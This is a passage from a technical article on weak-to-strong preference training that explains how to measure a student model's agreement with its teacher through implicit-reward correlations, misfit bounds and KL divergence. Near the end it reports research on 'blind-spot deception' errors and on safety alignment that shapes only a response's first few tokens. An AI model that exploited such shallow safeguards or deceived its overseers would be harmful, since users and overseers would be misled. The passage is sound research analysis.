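Researchers should calculate the correlation within each prompt and then average the results. Implicit rewards for different prompts aren't comparable, so pooling them can create a correlation where there is none:

| | Teacher's implicit reward | Student's implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, response A | 10 | 11 |
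| Prompt 1, response B | 11 | 10 |
| Prompt 2, response A | 1 | 2 |
| Prompt 2, response B | 2 | 1 |

The models rank the two responses to each prompt in opposite orders, so the correlation within each prompt is −1. If we pool the four responses, Spearman's correlation is 0.6, because both models happen to give higher numbers on the first prompt.

For data with only two responses per prompt, researchers can correlate the two models' differences in reward between the responses. These differences are comparable across prompts because subtraction cancels the term that the implicit reward leaves out. But if researchers always subtract the rejected response's reward from the chosen one's, two models that agree on every pair can have a correlation of zero, because the correlation then depends only on whether the differences are larger on the same pairs. Including each pair in both orders avoids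 this problem.

### Why a policy may not write what it prefers

All the measures so far use responses that someone else wrote. A policy can rank such responses exactly as its teacher does and still write something quite different, because a high implicit reward doesn't make a response likely. Chen and colleagues show how far the implicit ranking can depart from the ranking by raw probability. Let $c$ be the amount by which the starting model's log-probability for the rejected response exceeds that for the chosen one. The trained policy gives the chosen response the higher raw probability only when the DPO loss on that pair is at most

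$$-\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

The loss begins at 0.69, and the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly once the loss falls below that. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 20$, a value that about ten extra tokens in the chosen response could produce, the raw probabilities rank the pair correctly only once the loss falls to 0.13. With $\beta = 0.5$, which both Tao and Li and Afzali and colleagues used for their students, the loss has to fall to about 0.00005.

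In practice, DPO rarely corrects pairs that the model's raw probabilities rank wrongly. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on HH-RLHF and followed 1,000 of the training pairs. When validation loss was lowest, training had corrected the raw ranking of fewer than 10% of the pairs that the starting model ranked wrongly. A student could therefore agree with its teacher on most pairs by implicit reward while its raw probabilities still ranked nearly all of them as its starting model did. Chen and colleagues consider the raw ranking more important in practice because policies generate text from those probabilities.

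In a more extreme example, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B to prefer correct answers to a puzzle whose solution is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Its implicit reward was higher for the correct answer in 99.3% of test pairs, but the model never produced a correct answer when it had to write one itself. Their mathematical analysis shows that the implicit reward can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one without the total probability of correct answers growing by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the starting model had a one in $10^{20}$ chance of writing a correct answer, the trained model could rank answers perfectly and still almost never write a correct one.

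A policy's ranking accuracy can rise even while its responses get worse. Chen and colleagues tracked the ranking accuracy of Pythia-2.8B during DPO training along with its win rate, which a GPT-4 judge measured on 500 responses. Both rose at first, but as the policy moved further from its starting model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The labels in this experiment came from people, but a student trained on a teacher's labels could also agree with its teacher more and more while its responses get worse.

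### Comparing the texts that the models write

Researchers can compare the models' writing directly by having both answer the same prompts and measuring how similar the texts are. A simple measure is the number of different words that appear in both responses, divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J = \frac{|W_S \cap W_T|}{|W_S \cup W_T|}$$

where $W_S$ and $W_T$ are the sets of words in the student's and teacher's responses. Another method uses a separate model to convert each response into a vector, a list of numbers intended to represent its meaning, and calculates the cosine of the angle between the vectors.

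Word overlap is a poor guide to whether two responses give the same advice. "You should tell your sister" and "You should not tell your sister" share five of six words, for a score of 0.83, but give opposite advice. Two refusals in different words might score close to zero. Comparing vectors works better for paraphrases, but vectors can also place a sentence and its negation close together.

A similarity score also needs a baseline, since a single policy will give different answers to the same prompt at a temperature above zero. Researchers can compare two samples from the student to see how similar its own responses are, and compare the teacher with the policy trained on human labels to see how much similarity arises without the teacher's labels. A teacher with 125 million parameters writes much less fluently than a student with several billion, so their texts may differ greatly even if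 the student has adopted all the teacher's preferences.

A more direct test of whether those preferences affect the student's writing is to use the teacher's implicit reward to compare the student's response to each prompt with one from the student's starting model. The same test can be run on the policy trained on human labels, using its own starting model. If the teacher prefers the student's response on 70% of prompts but the other policy's response on only 55%, the teacher's preferences have probably influenced what the student writes. The comparison is cleaner if both policies share a starting model. People should also check some of the teacher's choices, particularly on prompts where a wrong answer could do harm.

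## What high or low correlation with the teacher shows

Tao and Li compared their models' responses and concluded that the student "effectively extrapolates beyond imitating the weaker teacher". For each HH-RLHF test prompt, they scored how similar each policy's response was to the one people had chosen, using the cosine between the two responses' vectors from BLEURT, a model built for comparing sentences. They then checked how well one policy's scores predicted another's.

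The $R^2$ between the scores of the student and the policy trained on human labels was 0.5789, so a straight-line fit on one policy's scores accounts for 58% of the variation in the other's. The $R^2$ between the student and the teacher was 0.4888. The correlations are the square roots of these values, 0.76 and 0.70.

### The case for extrapolation

The student's scores correlated less strongly with the teacher's than did the scores of a policy trained on human labels. If the student had only learned to imitate the teacher, its scores should have correlated more strongly, because all its labels came from the teacher.

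The choice of test prompts can't explain the gap, because with about 11,000 prompts, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.005. The result also fits Burns and colleagues' finding that larger students repeat fewer of their supervisors' errors. On this account, the student had already learned roughly what a good response looks like in pretraining, and the teacher's noisy labels were enough to make it apply what it had learned.

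### What the similarity scores compare

Both correlations compare the policies' responses with a third text, not with each other. On the question about healthy vegetables, the human-chosen response was only a request for clarification. A response recommending kale and one claiming that vegetables do nothing for health might be about equally unlike it, so two policies that wrote these responses could get similar scores while giving opposite advice. Geometrically, two vectors at 45 degrees on either side of a reference vector each have a cosine of 0.71 with it but 0 with each other.

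Conversely, two policies could write nearly the same response to every prompt and still have a low correlation if all the scores fell within a narrow range, because small differences in wording would then decide which scores were higher.

Much of the correlation probably comes from the prompts. For some prompts, the human-chosen response is short and generic, so almost any polite reply resembles it, while for others it is long and specific, so few replies do. This raises the correlation between any two policies, so the evidence for extrapolation has to come from the gap between 0.76 and 0.70.

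That gap could also arise because the student and the policy trained on human labels have the same size, pretrained model and training pairs. The teacher is smaller and has a different pretrained model and different training pairs. For about three-fifths of their shared pairs, the student and the policy trained on human labels also trained on the same preferred response.

### How a full copy could produce the same correlations

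Suppose that four independent factors explain how each policy's scores vary across prompts:

- The difficulty of the prompt accounts for 55% of the variance and affects all three policies alike.
- Model size accounts for 21%. Some prompts suit large models better than others, and the student and the policy trained on human labels share this pattern.
- The source of the labels accounts for 15%, which the student and teacher share.
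- Noise particular to each policy accounts for the other 9%.

A constant advantage on every prompt would not affect a correlation, so the size factor covers only differences between prompts. Under these assumptions, the correlation between two policies is the sum of the shares they have in common. Writing $S$ for the student, $T$ for the teacher and $H$ for the policy trained on human labels,

$$r_{SH} = 0.55 + 0.21 = 0.76, \qquad r_{ST} = 0.55 + 0.15 = 0.70$$

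The squares are 0.58 and 0.49, which match the published figures to two decimal places. Yet this student copied the teacher's label effect completely, and it correlates less with the teacher only because size explains more of the variance than the labels do.

A student that copied nothing from its teacher could produce the same two correlations if difficulty accounted for 70% of the variance, size for 6%, noise for 24% and the labels for none. The table shows which other measurements would distinguish the two cases.

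| Correlation | Student copied the whole label effect | Student copied nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Student and human-label-trained policy | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Student and teacher | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Human-label-trained policy and teacher | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Student and teacher, controlling for the human-label-trained policy's scores | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Student and teacher, controlling for difficulty | 0.33 | 0.00 |
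| Student and a second student trained on the same labels | 0.91 | 0.76 |

The correlation between the teacher and the policy trained on human labels is the easiest to obtain, because both models already exist. Tao and Li do not report it, and their two published figures only restrict it to between 0.07 and almost 1. Both larger policies differ from the teacher in size, so size can't explain why one correlates more with the teacher than the other. In the copying case, subtracting 0.55 from 0.70 recovers the 15% label effect.

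Researchers could also calculate a partial correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores move together after removing what a third set predicts:

$$r_{ST\cdot H} = \frac{r_{ST} - r_{SH}\,r_{TH}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SH}^2)(1-r_{TH}^2)}}$$

This gives 0.52 if the student copied the label effect and 0.36 if it copied nothing. The second figure is above zero because a single policy's scores measure difficulty imperfectly, so some of the shared difficulty remains. A better control would be the average score of many policies of various sizes that never trained on the teacher's labels. If that average captured difficulty perfectly, the partial correlation would be 0.15/0.45, or 0.33, if the student copied the full label effect and zero if it copied nothing.

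The student extrapolated only if the teacher's labels brought it closer to the policy trained on human labels, so showing that it did not copy the teacher does not establish extrapolation. Training another student on random labels tests this. If that student also correlates with the human-label policy at 0.76, their shared size and pretraining are enough to explain the similarity. If the correlation is only 0.65, the content of the teacher's labels probably contributed.

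### When disagreement measures improvement

A student may also differ from its teacher because it has corrected the teacher's errors. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found conditions under which the size of the disagreement measures the improvement. They studied models that predict numbers, not models that write text. Let $g$ be the correct values and let $d(a,b)$ be the average squared difference between two sets of predictions. They call $d(S,T)$, the difference between student and teacher, the misfit, and prove that

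$$d(S,g) \le d(T,g) - d(S,T)$$

In words, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit. The proof requires three conditions:

- The student fits the teacher's labels as closely as its class of functions allows.
- The class is convex, which means that any weighted average of two functions in it also belongs to it. This holds when training adjusts only a network's final linear layer.
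- The class contains the correct function, a condition known as realizability.

Suppose a teacher scores two essays 5 and 2, but both deserve a 3. The student's representation treats the essays as identical, so the student has to give them the same score, and the closest fit to the teacher's labels is 3.5 for both. The teacher's mean squared error is $(2^2 + 1^2)/2 = 2.5$, and the student's is $0.5^2 = 0.25$. The difference equals the misfit between the student and the teacher, $1.5^2 = 2.25$.

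The inequality holds because the student is the point in its class closest to the teacher, and the class is convex and contains the correct function. The lines from the student to the teacher and to the correct function therefore meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the teacher to the correct function is at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

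Now suppose the essays deserve 5 and 2. The teacher is right about both, and the student still scores each 3.5. The misfit is still 2.25, but it now equals the student's error. Realizability fails because the student can't represent the correct scores. Both models' outputs are the same as before, so comparing them can't show whether the student improved on the teacher.

Charikar and colleagues saw this reversal in simulations. When they made the more capable network the teacher, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy. The same happened with a small teacher and a large student when pretraining data were scarce, because the small network had learned the better representation. A larger student is therefore not always the stronger model in the sense the theorem requires.

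Where the student did have the better representation, the gain was close to the misfit on synthetic data, molecular properties, essay scores and French reviews. On Lipop, a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fats, students learned from the labels of eight teachers. For every teacher, the average reduction in error from teacher to student was slightly smaller than the misfit, by 0.04 to 0.17.

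*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification. The misfit becomes the KL divergence from the student's predicted probabilities to the teacher's. The guarantee requires the student to minimise this divergence, whereas ordinary training minimises the reverse divergence. It also still requires realizability.

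Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, dropped both convexity and realizability, at the cost of an extra term:

$$d(S,g) \le d(T,g) - d(S,T) + \epsilon$$

The distances here are averages over training runs as well as inputs. The extra term $\epsilon$ is small when the student's predictions are close to the average prediction of the teachers that could have produced that student. If we treat the teacher as fixed in the example where it scores both essays correctly, $\epsilon$ is 4.5. That is twice the misfit, so the inequality allows the student to be worse than the teacher by up to 2.25, and the student was worse by exactly that amount. Calculating $\epsilon$ requires the student's true error, so researchers can't use the formula to tell whether a student improved unless they already have correct answers.

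These theorems don't apply directly to Tao and Li's correlations. Their policies generate text, a task with no single correct function, and DPO does not fit the teacher's predictions by minimising a distance. A low correlation is also different from a large misfit. If a student's score were always two points above its teacher's, the correlation would be 1 and the misfit would be 4.

### Similarity before training

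Goel and colleagues asked whether a student gains more from a teacher whose mistakes differ from its own. They paired four weak teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three stronger students of 7 to 9 billion, and used each pair on 15 language tasks, for 180 training runs in all. Before training each student on its teacher's labels, they measured how similar the two models were with CAPA, their chance-corrected measure of agreement. They then trained the student with a version of Burns and colleagues' confidence loss and recorded how much its accuracy rose.

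The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, so students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to the teacher. However, a teacher that is much more accurate than the student will both differ from it and have more to teach it. Controlling for the difference in accuracy weakened the correlation to −0.35. Similarity then accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation in gains, compared with 72% before. The relationship is still statistically significant, but Goel and colleagues caution that it doesn't establish causation. They also tested only multiple-choice tasks.

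Averaged over all the runs, accuracy was 75.1% for the untrained student, 79.2% for the teacher and 82.5% for the student trained on the teacher's labels. The same strong model trained on correct labels reached 86.3%. The student trained on the teacher's labels was right on 71.9% of the questions that the teacher got wrong and the model trained on correct labels got right, and on 42.2% of the questions that the teacher got right and the model trained on correct labels got wrong.

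On the questions counted in the 42.2% figure, the teacher was correct, and a student that moved closer to the model trained on correct labels would have done worse. A lower correlation with the teacher is therefore not necessarily an improvement, even when the student moves closer to a policy trained on better labels.

Goel and colleagues measured similarity before training, when a difference means the teacher may have learned something the student hasn't. Tao and Li measured it after training, when a difference could mean that the student had corrected the teacher's errors or had failed to learn from it. The correlation of −0.85 is therefore no reason to treat a low correlation after training as a sign of improvement.

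Theoretical work on simplified models also links gains to differences between teacher and student. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) predicts a larger gain when their representations are less similar. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes a related result, in which the student inherits the teacher's noise only along directions that their representations share. A teacher and student from the same model family, such as OPT, may share more of these directions than two models from different developers.

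### Disagreement from noise or new errors

Sampling makes a policy's responses vary, so its similarity scores depend partly on chance. Suppose that two sets of samples from the student correlate at 0.85, as do two sets from the policy trained on human labels. Two sets from the teacher correlate at only 0.70, because a model with 125 million parameters writes more erratically. The standard correction for noisy measurement divides an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two repeat correlations:

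$$\frac{0.70}{\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.70}} \approx 0.91, \qquad \frac{0.76}{\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.85}} \approx 0.89$$

After the correction, the student is slightly closer to its teacher than to the policy trained on human labels. The repeat correlations are invented, but researchers can measure real ones by sampling two responses to each prompt.

Disagreement that isn't noise can still be a new error. Suppose that a teacher's average squared error is 4 and the misfit is 1. Under the conditions of Charikar and colleagues, the student's error is at most 3. Without them, a bound from Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, allows it to be as high as

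$$\left(\sqrt{4} + \sqrt{1}\right)^2 = 9$$

The same reasoning gives a minimum of $(\sqrt{4} - \sqrt{1})^2 = 1$. The student's error could therefore be a quarter of the teacher's error or more than twice the teacher's error.

Collecting more outputs does not show whether the student improved on its teacher. *Accuracy Is Not Value* constructs two cases with the same inputs, teacher and student but different correct answers. The misfit is 1 in both, yet the student does worse than the teacher in one case (an error of 4.25 against 3.25) and better in the other (8.25 against 11.25). Any method that uses no correct labels will therefore be wrong at least half the time, in one case or the other, about whether the student improved.

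Osooli and colleagues looked for one kind of new error in models trained on preference data, in which the student is confidently wrong about something the teacher is unsure of. They trained Llama teachers and students in four ways on each of two datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and measured each model's confidence in the human-preferred response on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted the student's errors where its confidence was below 0.25 and the teacher's was between 0.25 and 0.75.

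Such cases made up between 0.2% and 45.7% of the student's errors, depending on the dataset and training method. Their share correlated strongly with how widely the student's confidence varied (rank correlation 0.93 across the eight settings) and less strongly with how closely it followed the teacher's (0.60, not statistically significant). Osooli and colleagues treat these results as exploratory because there were only eight settings. They call such errors "blind-spot deception", but the measure does not test whether a model intends to deceive.

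Some of these errors may be exaggerated copies of the teacher's. If the teacher gives the human-preferred response a 45% probability and the student gives it 10%, both prefer the wrong response, but the misfit is large. DPO can produce this kind of error because the teacher's labels don't record how narrow a preference was.

### The four combinations

A correlation is high or low only relative to a baseline. The most useful baseline for the student's correlation with the teacher is the teacher's correlation with the policy trained on human labels. For the student's correlation with the policy trained on human labels, the most useful baseline is that policy's correlation with a student trained on random labels. The correlation between two students trained on the same labels shows how high a correlation could reach. Even with these baselines, each combination of results has several possible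 explanations.

If the student correlates highly with both models, the teacher may have passed on what the crowd workers' labels contained. But all three policies could share a style that the crowd workers rewarded, such as long, apologetic answers. Overlap in the models' pretraining text could also raise the correlations. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even across developers. If the starting model's scores correlate just as highly with those of the teacher and the policy trained on human labels, preference training probably added little to the similarity.

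A high correlation with the teacher and a low one with the policy trained on human labels is the clearest sign that the student copied the teacher. Shared pretraining is an unlikely explanation, because the policy trained on human labels started from the same pretrained model as the student. The student may have copied the teacher's mistakes, a preference for short answers, or judgements on which the teacher was right and the crowd workers were wrong. The low correlation could also come from a bad training run of the policy trained on human labels, which retraining it with a new seed would reveal. To find out whether the copying did harm, people need to judge the responses on which the two larger policies differ.

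In Tao and Li's result, the student's correlation with the teacher (0.70) is lower than its correlation with the policy trained on human labels (0.76), though 0.70 is low only by comparison. The student may have learned what people wanted even though its labels were imperfect. Alternatively, the two larger policies may resemble each other because of their size, their pretraining or the texts they trained on. They may also share a style that the teacher is too small to produce, such as fluent answers of several paragraphs. Noise in the teacher's responses would lower its correlation with both of them.

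When both correlations are low, the student may have learned very little, or training may have damaged it so that it writes repetitive or broken text. It may also have learned something that neither of the other models did, which could make it better or worse than both. A style of its own, such as answering everything in bullet points, would also lower both correlations. Training a second student on the same labels helps separate these explanations. If the two students don't correlate with each other either, the low correlations are mostly noise. If they do, the student's difference from the other two models is stable, and reading the responses can show what it is.

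## Measuring distance between policies with KL divergence

Tao and Li's correlations compare two policies indirectly, by measuring how closely each one's responses resemble a third text. KL divergence compares the probabilities that the two policies give to the same responses. Preference training uses it as a penalty, but researchers can also calculate it after training to measure how far apart two policies are.

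### Whole responses and single tokens

For a prompt $x$, the KL divergence from policy $p$ to policy $q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\log p(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $y \sim p$ means that $p$ writes the responses. Researchers usually average the result over many prompts. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a log-ratio of one nat means that a response is about 2.7 times as likely under $p$ as under $q$. The KL divergence is zero when the policies are identical and never negative.

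A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the divergence also splits into tokens:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Each term compares the two policies' probabilities for every possible next token, given the same text so far. Longer responses have more terms. At 0.05 nats per token, a 100-token response totals 5 nats and a 300-token response totals 15. A student that has learned to write longer responses can therefore appear further from its starting model than another policy does, even if its word choices have changed no more. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for this but makes a single large difference harder to detect in a long response, so researchers should report both the total and the per-token average.

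### Direction and choice of models

The order of the two policies matters because the first one supplies the responses. Suppose the policy trained on human labels adds a safety warning to half of its answers to a medical question, while the student adds one to 1% of them, and the two are otherwise identical. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{human}) = 0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.5} + 0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.5} \approx 0.64$$

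$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{human}\,\|\,\text{student}) = 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 1.61$$

If the student stopped giving warnings altogether, the first value would rise only to 0.69, while the second would become infinite. Responses sampled from the student give little sign of a behaviour it has lost, so researchers looking for missing warnings or refusals need responses from the policy trained on human labels.

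Some studies use a symmetric measure instead. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) averages the KL divergence in both directions. Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, used Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each policy with the average of the two and can't exceed about 0.69 nats. This limit keeps a few extreme values from dominating the mean, but that is a drawback when researchers are looking for those values.

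The KL divergence from the student to its starting model measures how far training moved the student. Tao and Li's two larger policies have different starting models, so researchers would have to measure both from their shared pretrained model.

Two policies can be equally far from the starting model and still behave very differently from each other. Suppose a starting model writes formally half the time, one policy trained from it always writes formally, and another never does. Each policy's KL divergence from the starting model is 0.69 nats, but the divergence between the two policies is infinite. Measuring the divergence between policies directly captures this difference, but interpreting the result requires a baseline, such as the divergence between two policies trained on the same human labels with different seeds.

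The divergence from the student to its teacher mostly reflects differences in size and fluency. If the student gives its own text an average log-probability of −1.5 per token and the teacher gives it −2.5, a 200-token response contributes 200 nats. A few nats due to copying would be undetectable in that total. Researchers can compare this divergence with the divergence from the policy trained on human labels to the same teacher, which includes most of the same gap, but the effect of copying would still be a small difference between two large, noisy numbers.

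### Estimating KL divergence from samples

Nobody can add up every possible response, so researchers estimate the divergence from a sample. The code in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* follows these steps:

1. Generate a response with the first policy.
2. Give the same tokens to both policies and record the log-probability each assigns to every token.
3. Add up each policy's log-probabilities and subtract the second total from the first.
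4. Average the result over many responses and prompts.

Suppose the student answers a question with three words, each a single token:

| Token | Student's probability | Starting model's probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.61 |
| your | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.00 |
| doctor | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| Whole response | 0.36 | 0.048 | 2.01 |

Three more responses have log-ratios of 5.1, −0.9 and 3.0. The estimate is the average of the four, 2.3 nats, with a standard error of 1.2. One log-ratio is negative because the starting model was more likely than the student to write that response. The average of a small sample can also be negative, although the true divergence can't be. If log-ratios keep varying this much, reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 600 responses.

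Responses need to be sampled with the same settings used to compute their probabilities. Tao and Li sampled theirs at a temperature of 0.7, so researchers using similar responses would have to compute both models' probabilities at 0.7 before taking logarithms, or sample again at a temperature of 1.

Responses from a dataset can't replace the policy's own when measuring KL divergence. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) describes DPO training on pairs of human-written responses. DPO made human-written responses less likely under the model in every setting. Yet when models had not already been fine-tuned on human responses, their generated text moved closer to human writing in three of four settings.

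Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, propose a less noisy estimator. A language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so researchers can calculate the exact divergence at each position of a sampled response and add up the results. Suppose the student begins with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, and the starting model does so 60% and 40% of the time. The ordinary method gives a log-ratio of 0.41 or −1.39 at this position, depending on which word the student happens to write. The exact calculation always gives

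$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.23$$

The estimate is still somewhat noisy, because every position after the first depends on sampled text. But it can't be negative, and it requires no extra runs of either model.

To test the method, Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 with DPO to write positive film reviews and measured the trained model's KL divergence from its starting model on 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, both methods averaged 6.76 nats, but the standard deviation was 0.16 for the ordinary method and 0.11 for theirs. Their method therefore cut the variance roughly in half, about as much as doubling the number of responses would.

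Many software libraries use a different correction, proposed by John Schulman. It adds $q(y)/p(y) - 1$ to each log-ratio, which makes every term non-negative and leaves the expected value unchanged, but the added term becomes very large when $q$ gives a sampled response a far higher probability than $p$ does. In Amini and colleagues' test, this estimator averaged 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute the lower average to numerical instability.

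These standard deviations don't include variation between training runs. Amini and colleagues ran reinforcement learning five times, using the ordinary method to estimate the penalty's gradient, and the final policies varied considerably in divergence and reward.

### Models with different tokenisers

OPT models share a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, but Tao and Li's Llama, Mistral and Gemma students split text differently from their OPT-125M teacher. Each student's next-token probabilities therefore cover a different vocabulary from the teacher's, so researchers can't compare the two position by position or use Amini and colleagues' estimator.

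When the student and teacher use different tokenisers, researchers can still compare the probability each model gives the whole text. They convert the student's response to plain text, split it again with the teacher's tokeniser, and subtract the teacher's total log-probability from the student's. Suppose the student splits "unhelpful" into "un" and "helpful", with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, while the teacher splits it into "unhelp" and "ful", with probabilities of 0.04 and 0.5. Both models give the word a probability of 0.02, so the log-ratio is zero even though the two splits share no tokens.

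To correct for length, researchers should divide by the number of characters or bytes rather than tokens, because the token counts differ. The result is approximate, because a tokeniser can often split a text in several ways and this method counts only the standard split. The result also depends on giving each model the prompt format and end-of-response marker it was trained with.

### Comparing quality at equal KL

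A policy can score higher because its labels were better or because training pushed it further from the starting model. A simplified calculation shows how much distance alone can contribute. Suppose the starting model's gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. Reweighting its responses by $\exp(r/\beta)$, as the optimal policy does, raises the mean reward by $s^2/\beta$ and produces a divergence of $s^2/(2\beta^2)$ nats. Combining the two shows that a divergence of $D$ nats raises the mean reward by $s\sqrt{2D}$. If a label source's preferences have only a correlation of $\rho$ with gold reward, and the two are jointly normal, the gain becomes

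$$\rho\, s\sqrt{2D}$$

The table takes $s = 1$, with a correlation of 0.6 for the teacher's labels and 0.8 for human labels.

| KL from the starting model | Gain with teacher's labels | Gain with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nats | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| 4 nats | 1.70 | 2.26 |
| 8 nats | 2.40 | 3.20 |

At any given distance, the policy trained on human labels scores higher than the student. But a student at 8 nats would score 2.40, while a policy trained on human labels would score 2.26 at 4 nats. In practice, more distance doesn't always help, as the falling win rate in Chen and colleagues' DPO experiment showed.

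Researchers can draw a curve for each set of labels by training several policies on it from the same starting model, with different values of $\beta$, and plotting each policy's gold reward against its measured KL divergence. Amini and colleagues used this design to compare two training methods, training 18 policies with each method and varying $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. Of the policies for which no other policy had both higher reward and lower divergence, 76% came from training with the less noisy estimator. Researchers could use the same count to compare two sources of labels.

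Another way to get a range of distances from a single trained policy comes from Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*. At each token, they combine the policy with its reference model:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{a}$$

Setting $a = 0$ gives the reference model and $a = 1$ gives the trained policy. Values in between produce a curve without further training, although a mixed policy may not behave like one trained to the same distance from the reference model.

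Tao and Li tested OPT-1.3B on HH-RLHF with $\beta$ set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The student's gold reward was high at 0.05 and 0.1 and declined at larger values, and the policy trained on human labels followed a similar trend. So their main result, which used 0.1, does not seem to depend on a value of $\beta$ that suited only the student. The decline makes sense if larger values kept both policies closer to their starting models. For labels with random errors at the teacher's rate, the best difference in implicit rewards, 0.43, corresponds to a difference in log-ratios of 8.6 nats at $\beta = 0.05$ but only 0.86 at $\beta = 0.5$.

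Policies trained with the same $\beta$ can have different KL divergences from the reference policy, and Tao and Li report no measured divergences. The teacher labels every pair by one fixed rule, while crowd workers disagree with each other, so the teacher's labels may be easier to fit. DPO could then move the student further from the reference policy than the policy trained on human labels, and part of the student's small lead in gold reward could come from that extra distance. Measuring the divergence of the ten policies in this experiment would test this.

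Comparing policies at equal KL divergence shows which labels produce more improvement for the same amount of change. Developers who only want the best policy may care more about the highest point on each curve.

### What an average KL hides

Suppose two policies are identical except on one prompt in a thousand, where they differ by 20 nats. Their mean KL divergence is

$$\frac{1}{1000} \times 20 = 0.02$$

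On that one prompt, the first policy's typical response is about 500 million times less likely under the second. The prompt could be a user asking for help deceiving an elderly relative. A random test set of 500 prompts has a 61% chance of containing no such prompt, in which case the estimate would be exactly zero. Researchers would need about 3,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

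A low mean KL divergence limits how much the rate of any behaviour, averaged over the same prompts, can differ between the policies. By Pinsker's inequality, the difference is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, or 10 percentage points for a mean of 0.02. This limit is far too loose to rule out a rare but serious failure, so researchers should also report the largest KL values and read the responses to the prompts where the policies differ most.

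A large divergence can also come from something trivial. Suppose training teaches a student to open 99% of its responses with a greeting that its starting model used once in a million, and changes nothing else. The greeting alone adds about

$$0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.000001} \approx 13.7$$

nats to every prompt, and the rarer responses without a greeting subtract less than 0.05. This student is almost 700 times further from its starting model than the two policies in the previous example are from each other, yet its advice is the same.

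### Where in a response training changes the policy

Measuring the divergence at each position can reveal a case like the greeting, where nearly all of the difference falls on the first few tokens. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern in real models. The researchers had Llama-2-7B's chat version answer 1,000 prompts and checked how the pretrained version ranked each token. The two versions had the same first choice at 77.7% of positions, and the chat version's choice was among the pretrained version's top three at 92.2%. Tokens that ranked lower were often greetings, linking words and disclaimers, and the KL divergence fell as responses went on.

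Lin and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mainly teaches style. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because their list of stylistic words includes "cannot" and "sorry", which can turn an answer into a refusal. The pretrained model may also predict the same later tokens as the chat model only because it is given the chat model's opening, which determines what comes next. Because they compared chat models with pretrained ones, the differences also include the effects of supervised fine-tuning.

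A few opening words can have a large effect on what a model does. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested pretrained models on 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when they made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". They then compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with their pretrained versions on harmful answers that another model had written. The per-token divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than later on. Safety training had changed how these models begin a response far more than how they continue a harmful one. (Because a third model wrote the answers, these figures describe the models' reactions to given text and don't add up to the KL divergence between them.)

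Preference labels may encourage this pattern. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found that DPO-trained models also differ most from their reference models in the early tokens. On one dataset, reward models trained on only the first 40% of each response reached 76.35% accuracy on a standard benchmark, compared with 75.85% for those trained on full responses. Accuracy fell to 69.92% when they kept only the first quarter. If the beginning is enough to predict which response people preferred, DPO can lower its loss by changing mainly the beginning. They caution that such training may improve scores while moving a model further from human values.

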